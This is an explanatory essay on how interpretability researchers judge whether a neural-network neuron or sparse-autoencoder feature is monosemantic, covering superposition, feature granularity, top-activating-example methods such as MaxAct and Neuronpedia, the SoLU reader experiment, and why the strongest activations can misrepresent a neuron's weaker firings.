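# Judging Whether a Neuron Is Monosemantic: Top-Activating Examples, Their Limits and the Alternatives

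## Neurons, activations and what monosemantic means

A neuron in an artificial neural network is monosemantic if it responds to one coherent concept, and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. The distinction comes from interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what networks learn and how they compute their outputs. A network is much easier to analyze if each of its parts has one meaning. To judge whether a neuron is monosemantic, researchers usually run a large collection of texts or images (the corpus) through the network, find the inputs that gave the neuron its highest values, and look for a common theme. Whether this procedure can show that a neuron is monosemantic depends partly on how the term is defined, and researchers disagree about the definition.

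### One number per input

Current language models, and many vision models, use an architecture called the transformer. It cuts its input into pieces, called tokens for text and patches for images, and represents each piece as a list of numbers, a vector, which successive layers update. Neurons sit in one kind of layer, the multilayer perceptron or MLP. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, write its computation for the piece at position $t$ as

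$$m_t = \phi(W_{\text{in}} h_t + b_{\text{in}})$$

where $h_t$ is the incoming vector, $W_{\text{in}}$ a matrix of weights that training has fixed, $b_{\text{in}}$ a list of constants, and $\phi$ a simple nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately. Each entry of $m_t$ is one neuron's activation on that token. So a neuron multiplies every number in the incoming vector by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through $\phi$. The language models in this study have between about 40 thousand and 2 million such neurons. A page of text gives each of them several hundred activations, one per token. For images, Dravid and colleagues average a neuron's activation over all the patches, which leaves one score per image.

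The function $\phi$ converts the weighted sum into the neuron's output. The simplest common choice, ReLU, replaces every negative sum with zero, while GELU, a smoother version, lets small negative values through. With either function, a neuron's output is near zero unless the input matches its weights well. Over a large corpus, most of a typical neuron's activations are close to zero, with a tail of large values. That tail can be very thin. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studies a small language model in which one unit responds to abbreviations of the journal name PLOS ONE in citations and is active on 0.02% of tokens. Someone drawing tokens at random would need about five thousand, on average, to find one that activates it, which is a good practical reason to look directly at the highest activations.

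We ask whether neurons are monosemantic, rather than other numbers inside the network, because it is at least plausible that concepts line up with neurons in an MLP layer, though nothing guarantees it. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, reserve the word "neuron" for places where the network's arithmetic singles out the individual entries of a vector. An MLP layer does this because $\phi$ treats each entry separately, so one cannot rotate the layer's axes without changing the output. Only linear operations surround the vector $h_t$ that runs between layers, so one could multiply it by an invertible matrix on the way in, undo the multiplication on the way out, and get the same output from completely different entries. There is therefore no reason to expect the individual entries of $h_t$ to mean anything.

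### Neurons with several meanings

The standard example of a polysemantic neuron is 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) report that it responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They cite feature visualisation, a technique that optimises an image to activate the neuron as strongly as possible, as evidence that the three share no subtler feature, such as a curve or a sheen. The resulting images contain a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

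The same network also has neurons with one apparent meaning. Its curve detectors respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, each neuron at its own orientation. Olah and colleagues give seven separate arguments that curves are what activates these neurons. They do not rule out other stimuli, but any that exist must be rare or produce weaker activations.

The problem seems to be worse in language models. Bricken and colleagues found a neuron, in a layer of only 512, that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Such mixtures make it harder to trace how neurons affect one another. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, there are in effect 25 connections to understand, all sharing a single weight.

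*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives a more formal definition. A neuron is polysemantic if there are two distinct concepts such that inputs containing either one produce a large activation, and if changing those activations alters the network's behaviour with respect to both. The second condition is causal, so reading examples cannot establish it. The first requires only that the concepts be distinct, while most informal definitions, including the one at the head of this section, make the stronger demand that they be *unrelated*. Navy blue and sky blue are distinct concepts, so if distinctness were enough, a neuron that responded only to the colour blue would count as polysemantic, as would nearly every neuron anyone has called monosemantic. If the concepts must be unrelated, someone has to decide what counts as a relation.

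### Polysemanticity and superposition

Superposition is a hypothesis about why researchers observe polysemantic neurons. According to the hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than a layer has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, meaning a combination of activations across neurons, instead of its own neuron.

In a layer of two neurons, concept A might produce the activations (1, 0), concept B (0, 1) and concept C (0.7, 0.7). The two neurons then represent three concepts, and later layers can tell from the pair of values which one is present, as long as only one is present at a time. If A and B occur together, each at strength 0.7, the pair is also (0.7, 0.7) and can't be distinguished from C. The scheme therefore works well only when concepts are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, so that they rarely occur together. It also makes both neurons polysemantic,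 since the first responds to A and C and the second to B and C.

So superposition implies polysemanticity, but polysemanticity can also occur without superposition. Suppose a two-neuron layer represents only two concepts, as (0.9, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.9). Both neurons respond to both concepts, yet there are no more concepts than neurons, and a change of axes would separate the concepts perfectly. Elhage and colleagues note that concepts might fail to line up with neurons by chance.

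Bricken and colleagues describe a less accidental way for a neuron to become polysemantic. Suppose a model has one neuron that is either on or off, and each example in its dataset contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, each followed by its own next token. Language models are usually trained to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so training favours the polysemantic neuron. This is not superposition, because the neuron's activation doesn't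 show whether A or B occurred. Bricken and colleagues also found polysemantic neurons in practice when they trained models under such strong pressure for sparsity that only one neuron could be active at a time.

Superposition has nonetheless been the default explanation for polysemanticity for years. Elhage and colleagues conceded in 2022 that people favoured it mostly because it seemed intuitively compelling, and rated their own results as moderate evidence for it. The survey by Barez and colleagues still classes it as a hypothesis for large language models, and cites work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which polysemanticity arose even though there were no more features than neurons. Someone who finds two themes among a neuron's examples has learned something about that neuron, but very little yet about how the whole layer stores concepts.

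### Sparse autoencoders

If concepts do correspond to directions, neurons are the wrong units to inspect, and one needs a way to find the directions. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few units drawn from a large set. For an activation vector $x$, the SAE of Bricken and colleagues computes

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i, \qquad f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i$$

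Each $d_i$ is a direction, $f_i(x)$ is the activation of SAE feature $i$, $W_e$ is a matrix of weights, and $b$, $b_d$ and $b_e$ are constants. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the $f_i$, and that penalty pushes most of them to zero on any given token. *Towards Monosemanticity* used 8 billion activation vectors recorded from the layer of 512 neurons to obtain sets of features of various sizes, and studied one set of 4,096 most closely.

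An SAE feature is computed the same way as a neuron (a weighted sum plus a constant, passed through a ReLU) and outputs one number per token, so any method for inspecting a neuron works unchanged on a feature. Features need inspecting just as much, because the SAE's training objective rewards accurate reconstruction from few active units, which doesn't guarantee that those units correspond to concepts.

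So far, SAE features appear to be more monosemantic than neurons, though not perfectly so. One member of Bricken and colleagues' team scored neurons and SAE features on the same rubric without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not form a hypothesis about it. He scored features separately at different levels of activation, and their median was 12, on a scale where the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) measured how much different concepts overlap in their most salient units. On a dataset of parts of speech, the overlap fell from around 38% for the original neurons to roughly 18% for an SAE with 16 thousand features.

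### How fine is one concept?

Whether the inputs that activate a neuron count as "unrelated" depends on how broadly they are described. Dravid and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to cats and dogs, which is monosemantic at the level of mammals and polysemantic at the level of species. Further measurements of the unit's activations would not settle which description to prefer.

SAEs make this visible because the person training them chooses how many features to allow. With 512 features, Bricken and colleagues found one specific to base64 text, which encodes arbitrary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. With 4,096 they found three, one mainly for letters within base64, one mainly for digits, and a third that took some work to identify. With 16,384 there were many more. They call this feature splitting. Anyone reading examples for the single base64 feature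 in the smallest set would reasonably have called it monosemantic, yet the larger sets split it into features that respond to different inputs and, in some cases, lead to different predictions.

Even a feature that responds to only one token may not be monosemantic. In the small feature sets, many features fired on every instance of a single token, such as the letter P at the start of a word. Bricken and colleagues suspect that these are bundles of several features. In larger sets, the P feature is replaced by a collection of features, each of which fires on P in a different kind of context and has its own effect on the model's output.

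*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) compares the number of features, $m$, with the number of meaningful concepts, $n_{\text{ideal}}$. If $m$ is smaller, either some concepts are missing or some features must cover more than one, which breaks monosemanticity. If $m$ is larger, some features may never activate in any meaningful way. This comparison assumes that $n_{\text{ideal}}$ has a definite value, but the number of concepts depends on how finely one divides them. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that there is an idealised set of features, which an SAE of unlimited size would return and which smaller SAEs summarise more coarsely. If they are right, the network itself determines a finest granularity, though it may be far too fine for anyone to read.

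### Concepts the reader does not have

A second difficulty is that a neuron might track a single coherent pattern that the person reading its examples has no name for. The examples would then seem unrelated, and the reader would wrongly conclude that the neuron is not monosemantic. Elhage and colleagues call such patterns alien features and concede that they could exist.

A neuron or feature can seem to follow no single rule until someone finds the right description. Olah and colleagues were at first confused by a family of neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to fine detail on one side of their field of view and slowly varying colour on the other. The neurons seemed simple once they had that description, because the contrast helps to locate the edge of an object against a blurred background. Similarly, the third base64 feature followed no obvious rule until Bricken and colleagues noticed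 that it responded especially to the string ICAgICAg, which is base64 for six spaces in a row. The feature fires on base64 strings that encode ordinary text. A reader who knew about base64 but didn't decode the examples would have seen random characters, some of which happened to activate the feature.

Whether such a neuron is monosemantic before anyone finds the description depends on what a concept is. *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (2024) defines a concept as an interpretable property of the input that most humans would recognise. Barez and colleagues define it as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts, and say explicitly that it need not have a natural human description. Under the narrower definition, an alien feature is not a concept, so a neuron that tracks it cannot be monosemantic. Under the wider one, the neuron can be monosemantic,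 but a reader's failure to find a theme is no longer strong evidence of polysemanticity.

Elhage and colleagues consider whether the neuron for cats and cars is a case of this kind. They cannot entirely rule out some deep commonality between a cat's paw and the front of a car, but they think the simpler explanation is that the network has grouped unrelated features together. I find this persuasive for this neuron, partly because its examples form several groups, each clear by itself, whereas the examples for the third base64 feature formed a single group with no visible rule.

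The reply is persuasive for the cat-and-car neuron, partly because that neuron's examples form several groups, each clear by itself, whereas the examples for the third base64 feature formed a single group with no visible rule.

However, inputs that fall into clearly separate groups can still activate a feature for one reason. One SAE feature in the smallest set activates most strongly on the word "the" in mathematical prose, but also on words such as "special" and "this". These words look like an odd mixture, but a mathematical noun phrase tends to follow them, and the feature raises the probability of words like "denominator". Similarly, a feature for DNA sequences fires on part of the prefix 5'-, which is not itself DNA but usually precedes it. In both cases, the feature's effect on the output connects the inputs, and someone who looked only at the activating tokens could easily miss this.

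A grouping can be useful to a model even if its members have nothing in common. The one-neuron model fires on A or B because doing so lowers the loss. Real neurons can be hard to classify. Bricken and colleagues found one that responds to a mixture of languages other than English. They interpreted it as superposition, because languages almost never occur together and so can share a neuron with little interference. But the neuron could also be read as representing a single concept, text that is not in English.

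### Relative to which concepts?

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that polysemanticity is relative to the human vocabulary. They treat a concept as a set of inputs, so the concept "tiger" is the set of all tiger images. The inputs on which a neuron's activation is above zero also form a set, so each neuron corresponds exactly to one concept. In their example, a neuron that fires on tigers and cars counts as polysemantic only because people have a word for each but no word for the two together. They also cite Cammarata (2026) for the claim that seemingly polysemantic neurons often detect a single coherent pattern.

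The argument is valid if any set of inputs counts as a concept, but that premise is easy to reject. On the older, Platonic view, a concept exists independently of its instances, and an arbitrary collection of tigers and cars need not correspond to one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this view but use sets because interpretability researchers in practice infer concepts from examples. If every set qualifies, every neuron is monosemantic and the word no longer distinguishes one neuron from another. To make the word informative, researchers have to fix a list of admissible concepts in advance, which they can then use to compute a score. Even if one rejects the premise, one can still conclude that "monosemantic", like "tall", needs a standard of comparison.

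Much of the research only needs to compare how monosemantic neurons are. Elhage and colleagues changed the activation function $\phi$ in several language models and tested whether their neurons became easier to interpret. In randomised and blinded experiments, the share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear hypothesis rose from 35% to 60%, though the gain was smaller in the largest models. A judge with a stricter idea of what makes a concept would have produced different percentages, but the difference is still informative because this judge applied one standard to both kinds of model without knowing which was which.

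Dravid and colleagues tested whether Rosetta Neurons, whose activations closely match those of a neuron in an independently trained model, become more selective as models grow. For vision models, they showed GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that accepts images, the twenty images that most activated a neuron and asked whether a single visual feature explained them all. They disclaim any fixed definition of monosemanticity and argue that the method suits a relative claim. Rosetta Neurons were judged increasingly monosemantic in larger models, and other neurons were not. As the number of images increased from 2 to 50, the share of neurons judged monosemantic fell, but the gap between Rosetta Neurons and other neurons stayed about the same.

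That is decent evidence that the ranking does not depend on how many examples the judge sees, but it may still depend on granularity, meaning how broad a pattern can be and still count as one feature. The instructions to GPT-5.4 are rather generous, since they allow a texture, or a pattern with no easy name, to count. If each neuron in one group responds to a single species and each neuron in another responds to mammals in general, a judge that accepts "mammal" as one feature will rate the two groups equal, while a judge that insists on species will rank the first far above the second. A comparison at a fixed granularity is meaningful, but its result may hold only at that granularity. Repeating the comparison with a coarser instruction and a finer one would test this.

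## How top-activating examples are read

In that comparison, the judge, GPT-5.4, read top-activating examples, a job people have usually done by hand. The procedure has a few steps, but each involves a choice that can change the verdict, and research groups make different choices.

### From corpus to verdict

A researcher starts by choosing a corpus, runs it through the network and records the neuron's activation on every token. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls the next step MaxAct and defines the examples to keep as

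$$\mathcal{I}_m = \underset{\mathcal{X}' \subset \mathcal{X},\ |\mathcal{X}'| = K}{\arg\max} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{X}'} f_{<l}(x)\, w_m^{\top}$$

Here $\mathcal{X}$ is the corpus, $K$ is the number of texts to keep, and $f_{<l}(x)\, w_m^{\top}$ is the activation of unit $m$ on text $x$, computed by multiplying the network's representation of the text by the unit's weights. Each text contributes to the sum separately, so the set that maximizes it is the $K$ texts with the highest activations.

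The formula gives each text a single activation, but a neuron produces one for every token. The usual solution is to rank each text by its highest token activation. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) ranked 10,000 prompts this way and kept the top 20 for each neuron. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), a tool for inspecting neurons, draws on 45,734 texts, a little over 20 million tokens, and keeps 16 examples per list. Each text can appear only once in a list, so one document with many high activations cannot fill it.

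Texts can be many paragraphs long, and most researchers show only part of each. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* deletes tokens from the start of a prompt as long as the neuron keeps at least 80% of its activation, which leaves roughly the context needed to activate the neuron. According to *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, pruning finds more of the relevant examples than plain MaxAct but is less precise.

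The researcher then uses colours or numbers to mark how strongly each token activated the neuron, and gives the texts to a reader, who may be a person or a language model. The reader looks for a shared pattern and either describes it or reports that there isn't one.

### From image patches to language models

The method was common in vision research before people applied it to language models. Activation maximisation originally meant searching for the input image that gives a unit its highest activation. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) explains that one can restrict the search to images in an existing dataset. Many vision networks apply the same detector at every position in an image, which produces a channel of activations. Ranking images by the highest activation in the channel favours images in which a small region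 activates the detector strongly, so a reader can look at that region instead of the whole image.

In the Distill article *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues examined photographs that strongly activated their curve detectors alongside other evidence, such as synthetic images and the network's weights. Later work has often relied on the top-activating examples alone.

Geva and colleagues (2020) recorded the neuron activations of a small transformer trained on WikiText, and others have since repeated their procedure on much larger models. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the human reader with a language model, GPT-4. They gave it the five texts that most activated a neuron in GPT-2, an older and smaller model, along with the activations, and asked it to describe what the texts had in common.

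### Neuronpedia and MaxAct*

Neuronpedia, an open-source platform, does the early steps in advance and publishes the results. It covers 8.6 million MLP neurons in 10 models, according to its *Introduction*, and a much-used collection of SAE features. *Announcing Neuronpedia* traces the platform's pages to the feature dashboards that Anthropic released for its own SAEs. A typical page shows the top activations, some statistics and the output tokens that the feature makes more or less likely. Visitors can also type in their own text to test a theory, according to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*. For one set of features in Google's Gemma 2 9B, Neuronpedia selected 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about 3 million tokens, as the dashboard corpus.

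Most pages also carry a label written by a language model. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) reproduced the automatic pipeline by giving the explainer the five top-activating sentences as pairs of tokens and activations. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) could not find full documentation of the procedure for *Circuit Insights*, so the details are somewhat uncertain. Another explainer, Neuronpedia's *np_max-act*, shows the model 24 tokens around each maximum and requires concise labels, such as "cute", "many" and "opinions, preferences, evaluations".

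One explanation stored on Neuronpedia consists of the explainer's own working. It lists ten tokens with maximum activation: "Lookout", "alan", "something", "DIAG", "time" twice and "locked" four times. The explainer therefore had to look for something in common among only six different tokens.

MaxAct*, a baseline in *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025), uses about 2.3 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text. For each neuron or SAE feature, it keeps the 1,000 sentences with the highest activations and gives a language model a random sample of them, typically 15. Sampling at random helps avoid outliers, because the very highest activations may be unusual even for that neuron. The main prompt marks activating tokens with curly brackets, adding more brackets for stronger activations, and instructs the model to return "NO CONCEPT FOUND" if the sentences have no coherent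 theme.

Drawing 15 examples from the top 1,000 is likely to reveal a second meaning only if that meaning is fairly common there. If one in five of the 1,000 sentences belonged to an unrelated concept, 15 draws would miss them all about 4% of the time ($0.8^{15}$), and five draws would miss them all about 33% of the time. If one in twenty did, 15 draws would miss them all about 46% of the time.

On an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, descriptions from MaxAct* beat the ones on Neuronpedia, with a purity of 0.69 against 0.60. Purity measures how exclusively strong activations go with the described concept. I would not read too much into the gap, because Puri and colleagues had tuned their prompts with the same evaluation framework.

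### The SoLU experiment

The best-documented case with human readers is a blinded experiment by Elhage and colleagues, who introduced an activation function called the softmax linear unit (SoLU). Because establishing what a neuron responds to can take a lot of work, they measured only whether a person could find a plausible interpretation of a neuron after looking at it briefly.

Three of the authors acted as readers. For each neuron, the reader typically saw 20 snippets, each a few paragraphs long, with shades of red showing how strongly the neuron fired on each token. After one or two minutes, the reader marked the neuron interpretable if a single rule or category, such as the word "apple" or any phrase relating to music, explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. The team drew 600 neurons, 60 from an ordinary model and 60 from a SoLU model at each of five sizes.

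The rise from about 35% to 60% holds for models of 1 to 40 layers. Pooled over the four model sizes in that range, the difference is more than five standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. At 64 layers the shares were 33% and 42%, but with only 60 neurons in each group, that gap could easily be noise.

The three readers disagreed on the size of the effect. All three marked about 60% of SoLU neurons as interpretable, but one marked only about 20% of ordinary neurons, while the other two marked about 40%. When the team discussed this afterwards, the reader who marked 20% seemed to have a higher bar and to be less willing to ignore small activations. That fits how SoLU works, since it shrinks small activations and so gives a strict reader fewer reasons to reject a neuron.

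SoLU is defined as $\text{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \text{softmax}(x)$, where softmax turns a layer's values into positive shares that sum to one and gives the largest values most of the total. The vector (4, 0, 0, 0) passes through almost unchanged, while (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). SoLU therefore preserves a concept that has its own neuron and nearly erases one spread over many neurons. Used alone, it made a model perform like one 30–50% smaller. Adding LayerNorm, which rescales the layer's vector to a standard size, recovered the lost performance but can also bring the shrunken concepts back to full strength. The readers saw only activations from before this rescaling.

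Elhage and colleagues warn that SoLU may make some features easier to interpret by hiding others in small activations, so someone who looked only at the SoLU activations could wrongly believe they understood all the features. One of them sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". Unrelated examples were much more common after the rescaling, at least among weak activations, though he did the sorting informally and without blinding.

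They had hoped that a neuron that is monosemantic when it activates strongly would usually be monosemantic in general. Further experiments after publication made them more pessimistic about this, especially once someone optimises for large activations to look monosemantic. The rise to 60% is good evidence about strong activations, a narrower result than it first appeared.

### Why researchers read the top

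Collecting top-activating examples takes little compute, but reading them takes a person a long time. *Exploring Llama 3 8B MLP Neurons* collected the top 32 snippets for every MLP neuron in a model of 8 billion parameters, using 4 million examples and about 12 hours on one GPU. The model has 458,752 such neurons, so a person who spent one to two minutes on each would need between 7,600 and 15,300 hours. This is the main reason to use language models as readers.

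Top-activating examples are also texts that people actually wrote, and a reader can check a proposed pattern against each one. The alternative is to optimise an input until it activates the neuron strongly. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (2024) did this for a neuron that responds to phrases like "for example" and obtained prompts such as "ie for example" and "so for eged example". These prompts show that several trigger phrases together produce a larger activation, which would be hard to learn from natural text, but they are less informative about what the neuron does in ordinary use.

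Another argument for reading the top examples is that large activations affect the network most. A neuron multiplies a fixed output vector by its activation and adds the result to the vector that runs between layers, so an activation of 10 has ten times the direct effect of an activation of 1. If weak activations are mostly noise, ignoring them loses little. Golimblevskaia and colleagues think reading the top examples makes particular sense for MLP neurons, whose activations are often noisy, but they prefer to sample the whole distribution for the sparser units they study.

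However, weak activations can matter in total because there are so many of them. Suppose a neuron outputs 10 on one token in 10,000 and 0.5 on one token in 20. The strong activations contribute 0.001 to its mean activation over all tokens, and the weak ones contribute 0.025, or 25 times as much. Whether that total is important depends on what the weak activations do, which the top examples don't show.

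### The four premises

Going from "the top examples share a theme" to "the neuron is monosemantic" requires four premises:

1. The top examples represent the rest of the activation range.
2. The corpus represents the inputs that matter.
3. The reader reports a pattern only where there is one.
4. The pattern is one concept.

Judging a neuron by its top examples relies on the premise that they represent the rest of its activations. In the MaxAct* corpus, a neuron active on 1% of tokens would have about 23 million activating tokens, and 1,000 examples would be one in 23,000 of them. Reading more top examples helps little. When Puri and colleagues raised the number from 5 to 50, the purity of descriptions for ordinary neurons rose from 0.59 to 0.62. The premise is also known to fail for some neurons. For instance, the "for example" neuron responds mainly to such phrases only when its activation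 is above 5. If this premise fails and the others hold, one can still conclude that the neuron responds to one concept when it fires strongly.

The theme a reader finds can change with the corpus even when the network stays the same. Which inputs matter depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know how a chatbot will behave cares about conversations, but over a third of the MaxAct* corpus, by size, consists of scientific papers and abstracts. Filtering also affects which examples a reader sees. Puri and colleagues split their texts into single sentences, drop the shortest and longest, and delete those that contain only numbers or special characters. These are reasonable ways to get clean examples, but a neuron that responds to something several paragraphs back would lose the context it depends on, and one that responds to tables of figures might lose its best examples.

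The reader may also see a pattern that isn't there, or one that is too broad. Elhage and colleagues point out that they showed readers no negative examples, meaning texts that fit the proposed pattern but leave the neuron inactive, unless one happened to occur in the same snippet. A neuron that fires on only some phrases about music could therefore be mistaken for one that fires on music in general. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) partly addresses this by also giving a language model texts with zero activation and telling it to rule out any theme that occurs in them. But random inactive texts rarely resemble the texts that activate the neuron, so this catches very broad themes more easily than slightly broad ones.

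Labels for the same neuron can differ widely. For the first neuron in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, Neuronpedia has a label from GPT-4 Turbo about names of people and places, and another from GPT-5 about an NBA player and sequences of repeated numerals. At least one of these is a poor description. Agreement is more encouraging. For example, four language models all connected a feature in Gemma 2 9B with the word "describe" or related words. But the models might share a mistake if they all see the same examples.

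Another premise is that the pattern is one concept. GPT-5's label may describe the examples accurately, but a basketball player and repeated numerals are two concepts, and joining them with "and" does not make the neuron monosemantic. Puri and colleagues allow a feature to encode several unrelated topics as long as the description covers them all, so a polysemantic neuron can have a good description in their sense. Even a label without an "and" can cover several concepts, depending on how finely one divides them. Under the SoLU rule, a neuron also passes if up to a fifth of its strongest firings have nothing to do with the theme.

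### From mixed examples to "polysemantic"

Researchers also call a neuron polysemantic when its top examples look mixed. This requires less evidence than showing that a neuron is monosemantic, which means ruling out unrelated activations anywhere in its range. Two clear groups of examples are enough to show that a neuron responds to two unrelated concepts, whatever its weaker activations look like. The corpus also matters less, since it only has to contain both groups. The reader still has to be right that the groups are real and unrelated.

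When the examples show no pattern, the verdict is much weaker. The reader may not know the relevant concept, such as base64 strings that encode ordinary text, or may have given up too soon. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in their largest model might represent more sophisticated concepts, which one or two minutes of inspection would often miss. Golimblevskaia and colleagues note that a reader cannot always tell from a feature's activations which earlier tokens caused it to fire, so a reader who relies on the highlighting may look for a theme among the wrong words.

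The top examples can also come from the wrong part of a neuron's behaviour. Many recent models, including Llama and Gemma, use gated neurons, which multiply two numbers computed from the input:

$$\text{activation} = \text{Swish}(x_{\text{gate}}) \cdot x_{\text{in}}$$

Swish, like GELU, is a smooth variant of ReLU. The activation is the product of two numbers that can each be positive or negative, so a positive activation can come from two positive numbers or two negative ones. When both are negative, the activation tends to be small, because Swish never goes far below zero.

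Gerstner and Schütze examined a neuron of this kind in the last layer of OLMo-7B, an open language model. Where both numbers were positive, they found no obvious pattern. The strongest activation was on "door" and the next on the end of "volcanoes". Both numbers were negative on about 17% of tokens, and there the strongest activations were closely related to the word "again". They often occurred on a token such as "once", where "again" was a plausible next word. A conventional list of the largest positive activations would have contained only cases where both numbers were positive, so a reader would probably have called the neuron polysemantic or uninterpretable.

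## What the strongest activations leave out

The first premise, that the top examples represent the rest of the activation range, fails for any neuron that responds strongly to one concept and weakly to another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neuron fires on 50,000 tokens in a corpus. 5,000 of them concern concept A, with a mean activation of 7 and a maximum of 10. The other 45,000 concern an unrelated concept B, with a mean of 3 and a maximum of 6. A reader of the top 20 examples would see only A. The same is true of the top 1,000, because at least a quarter of A's tokens, or 1,250, must have activations above 6 for A's mean to reach 7.

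Concept B, which the reader never sees, makes up 90% of the firings. It also supplies 79% of the total activation (45,000 × 3 = 135,000, against 35,000 for A). If B's mean were 0.3 instead of 3, it would still make up 90% of the firings, but A would supply 72% of the total activation (35,000 of 48,500), and one might reasonably treat B as background noise. The top 20 examples could be the same in both cases, so a reader can't use them to determine which kind of neuron this is.

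Drawing firings at random doesn't solve the problem. Twenty random firings miss A with probability $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%, and it takes 44 draws to push that below 1%. Even when A turns up, the reader may dismiss it. A typical draw has two A tokens and eighteen B tokens, and the readers in the SoLU experiment only required a theme to explain 80% of the strongest firings. If a reader applied the same rule to random firings, up to four A tokens in twenty would count as exceptions, so the neuron would pass as a B neuron in about 96% of draws, even though it would pass as an A neuron on its top examples.

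### Sampling across the range

Bricken and colleagues observe that many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic from their top examples alone, and they thought their team's earlier evaluations had relied too heavily on those examples. For their blinded comparison of neurons and SAE features, they therefore sampled evenly from 11 equal intervals between zero and each unit's maximum activation. With this method, a reader would see both A and B for the invented neuron, because the top four intervals contain only A and the lower ones contain plenty of B.

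The annotator first formed an interpretation from two kinds of evidence, the examples in all the intervals and the output tokens that the unit made more likely. He then gave points on a rubric with a maximum of 14:

- up to 3 for his confidence in the interpretation
- up to 5 for how well the highlighted tokens fitted it
- up to 3 for how well the promoted output tokens fitted it, plus 1 if some did not fit but had clearly smaller effects than those that did
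- up to 3 for how specific the interpretation was

Only a unit that has lost points on its output tokens can receive the extra point, so the maximum is 14, not 15. He scored 412 intervals across 162 features and neurons, judging each interval separately against the overall interpretation. The median of 12 for features is therefore a median over intervals, and the high-activation intervals fitted their interpretations better than the low-activation ones.

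This result is more informative about the typical feature than about any particular one, because 412 intervals over 162 units is about two and a half of the 11 per unit. Sampling from equal intervals also doesn't show how many firings each interval contains. If B's mean were 0.3, more than half of the invented neuron's firings would fall in the lowest interval, which would count for one eleventh of the evidence. So interval sampling is good at finding a second concept but poor at showing how common it is.

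Bricken and colleagues suggest that a feature may be less consistent at low activations because the SAE has learned a direction at a slight angle to the right one. Suppose the learned direction is tilted 10 degrees toward the direction of another concept, which is at right angles to the intended one. When only the intended concept is present, at strength 10, the feature's activation is about $10\cos 10° \approx 9.8$. When only the other concept is present at that strength, the activation is about $10\sin 10° \approx 1.7$. The feature then looks clean near its maximum and mixed at low activations, even though the network represents the two concepts separately. In that case the weak activations reveal a flaw in the SAE. This explanation doesn't apply to a neuron, because its weak activations are part of what the network itself computes.

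### Checking activations against a rule

For a few features, Bricken and colleagues could avoid human judgement altogether, because a program can recognise the concept. One of their features seemed to respond to Arabic script. They gave each token a score based on a likelihood ratio,

$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic script})}{P(s)}$$

where $s$ is a stretch of text that ends at the token. By Bayes' rule, the ratio equals $P(\text{Arabic script} \mid s)\,/\,P(\text{Arabic script})$. About 0.13% of the training tokens are Arabic, so a string made up entirely of Arabic characters is roughly 770 times as likely under the hypothesis as in text generally, which gives a score of about 6.6. If the string contains any other character, they set the numerator to $10^{-10}$ and the score becomes strongly negative. They computed this for several stretches ending at the same token and kept the highest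 score, because a feature may be responding to earlier tokens too.

Arabic script accounted for 81% of the tokens that activated the feature. The share was 98% where the activation was above 5 but only 25% where the feature was barely active. Someone who read only the top examples would have described the strong activations correctly but missed that most of the weakest ones were on other tokens.

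However, 25% is still about 190 times the base rate of 0.13%, so even the weakest activations are very informative about whether text is Arabic. The test also undercounts Arabic somewhat, because it treats characters that Arabic shares with other scripts, such as punctuation, as non-Arabic. A similar test for the DNA feature had the same problem. In a grid of examples from four activation levels, all but two of the disagreements between the feature and the test were DNA that the test had missed, for instance because of a space between triplets.

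Some of the lack of specificity at low activations may come from the particular SAE or training run. Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer on the same data from a different random start, then trained a new SAE on it. One of the new SAE's features had activations that correlated at 0.91 with those of the Arabic feature, and it was more specific than the original at activations between 0 and 1.

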